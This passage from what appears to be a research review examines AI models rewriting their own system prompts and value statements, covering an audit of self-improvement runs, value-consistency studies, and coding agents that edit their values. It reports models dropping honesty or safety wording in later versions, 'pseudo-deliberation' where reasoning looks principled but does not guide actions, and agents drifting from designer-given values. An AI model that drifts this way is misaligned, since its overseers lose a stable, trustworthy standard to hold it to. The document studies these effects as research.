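| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 9 |

Grok's three improvement runs ended early because they hit a technical limit, so it might have stopped later. The two Claude models, which always stopped, also rejected a much larger share of their own proposals. Opus rejected 71.6% and Sonnet 68.2%, while GPT-4o rejected 3.6%.

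A model may have stopped because it recognized a good prompt or because it no longer questioned a bad one. To check whether the changes were improvements, Stroganov took test questions that the models had written in improvement mode and generated new answers with the system prompts from before and after a change. The same model, running with the older prompt, then chose the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced each one. It judged each pair in both orders, and if its choice depended on the order, Stroganov counted the answers as indistinguishable.

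| Model | Comparisons | New prompt better | Old prompt better | Indistinguishable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Opus did best, though over only ten comparisons. Most of the Claude models' wins came from their first version, and their six later changes showed no overall benefit, so stopping early probably did little harm. GPT-5.1's changes more often made its answers worse, and the judge often preferred the shorter, more focused answers from its older prompts. Across all five models, a first self-written prompt beat having no prompt in only 9 of 16 comparisons.

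GPT-4o's 20 ties could mean that its rewrites did not change its answers, as Stroganov concludes, or that the judge always picked whichever answer came first, which would produce ties even if the answers differed. A second judge gave similar results, but it was the same model without a system prompt, so it may have had the same bias. Using a different model as judge would help settle this.

The models' own tests were weaker than this audit. In their 631 notes and explanations from improvement mode, the models never considered that a difference between two test conversations might be due to chance. A model that treats one conversation as decisive can easily approve a change that does nothing.

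### Which stated values persisted

Stroganov also tracked which values the models wrote into their prompts. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in at least five of the nine runs for every model, usually from the first version onwards. Helpfulness did so for every model except GPT-4o, where it appeared in four runs. No model wrote a value that favoured deception, manipulation or the pursuit of power.

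Other content was less stable. In 22 of the 54 runs, the model included wording about honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty and then dropped it in a later version. In one run, Sonnet cut a 269-word prompt to eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." In happiness mode, GPT-4o described itself as an AI at first but had stopped by its tenth version.

A happiness run by Gemini resembles the review against the latest plan. The model gave itself a series of identities, such as the Weaver and the Gardener, and criticized the previous one in each new version. It replaced the Weaver with the Gardener, for instance, because a tapestry does not grow. Old identities returned every four or five versions. The model had only the latest version as a standard and kept finding reasons to change it, so this kind of review can keep changing a goal as well as fix it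 in place.

Reflection may explain little of why some values persisted. When Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without any rewriting, each model's answers resembled its own final prompts more than the other models' final prompts. The most likely explanation is that the same training shaped both the answers and the prompts. A value that comes from the weights would keep reappearing even if the model's reviews had no effect.

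The wording of a prompt also doesn't establish how a model behaves. GPT-4o kept its vocabulary of shared values through 100 rewrites, but the audit detected no effect of those rewrites on its answers. Conversely, Sonnet did not name safety as a value in any of its runs, because the Claude models wrote it into their prompts as a rule instead. The audit measured which answer was better, not whether the model was still honest or safe. Testing that would require putting each version of the model in situations where honesty or safety had a downside.

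### Reasoning about values before acting

A reflection step can also change what a model appears to value. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and placed the answers on ten scales from Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which include security, achievement and power. They conclude that the values a model expresses depend jointly on its weights, prompt and reasoning, and that new prompts or step-by-step reasoning can shift some of these values, while others change only with retraining. If so, when a model is asked to reflect on its values, its reasoning helps produce the answer and does not simply reveal those values.

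Zhang and colleagues call the resistance of some values to correction "rigidity". Part of their evidence comes from an emoji-prediction task, where models often repeated the same wrong answer across five separate attempts. This persistence comes from the models' weights rather than from entrenchment.

Reflection might still be useful if it made a model act on its values more consistently. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, found that it usually made models act on them less consistently. They gave models personal dilemmas and asked, for each of Schwartz's ten values, whether advice to the person should encourage it, discourage it or stay neutral. The models then wrote the advice, once immediately and once after reasoning in four steps. Another model identified the values in the advice, and the researchers scored how well these matched the values the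 models had stated.

| Model | Match, immediate advice | Match, after reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

On 500 dilemmas, the match fell by about 0.04 in three of the four models and rose by 0.02 in Gemini. These changes are small but unlikely to be chance. Rakshit and colleagues call the failure "pseudo-deliberation", meaning reasoning that looks principled but doesn't make the model's actions fit its principles.

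The lower match may partly reflect more selective advice, because advice that does not mention a value is scored as neutral towards it. GPT-4o often discussed stimulation, power or achievement in its reasoning and then left them out of its advice. A person might do the same after deciding that these considerations mattered less than others.

Rakshit and colleagues also tried correcting the models, and found that rewriting the finished advice worked better than repairing the reasoning before it. Like the earlier finding that planted errors in reasoning often don't reach the answer, this suggests that the answer depends only loosely on the reasoning. However, the system that corrected the advice used the same judge that scored it, so editing the advice could raise the score directly, while editing the reasoning could raise it only if the model then wrote different advice.

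### Coding agents that edit their own values

*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) studied values in agents that write and improve programs rather than give advice. Each agent worked through 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes, with only its code and notes as memory between sessions. At the start of every session, it read a file that included a short statement of values, such as "openness", which favoured bold changes, or "conservation", which favoured proven methods.

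In the main experiments, the system restored this statement to its original wording before each session. Programs written under the same values were more alike than chance would predict, and on some tasks the resemblance grew over time. For a programming-contest problem about drawing a polygon, the researchers identified the five programs most similar to each one. After the first session, an average of 20% of these came from agents with the same values, and after the last session, 33% did. In each session, the agent built on code written under the same values in earlier sessions, so the earlier code and the instructions both led the agent toward those values.

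The researchers then repeated the polygon problem but let the agents edit their values and carry the changes forward.

| Starting values | Final score, fixed values | Final score, editable values |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |
| Self-enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 |
| Self-transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 |
| Unrelated text | 549,616 | 542,313 |
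| None | 550,220 | 552,375 |

The gap between the highest and lowest average shrank from 60,383 to 20,391, about a third of its original size, as openness became less of an advantage and conservation less of a disadvantage. Repeating an experiment tends to bring extreme results closer to the middle, but chance probably explains only part of the narrowing, because every openness run had beaten every conservation run when values were fixed.

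The edited statements grew to several times their original length, and most became highly specific to the task. An agent that starts with a general preference for bold changes and ends with advice on drawing polygons has, in a sense, replaced its values with its latest plan. The change improved the conservation score, but the original statement no longer guided the agent as its designers had intended.

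The agents could have scored similarly while still holding different values, since different approaches can work equally well. The reading of the edited statements was also preliminary, and the experiment covered only one task, with ten runs for each set of values. A useful follow-up would require the agent to compare each edit with the original statement before adopting it. If the differences between the groups then remained, that would be evidence that reviewing edits against a fixed standard can keep an agent's values stable.
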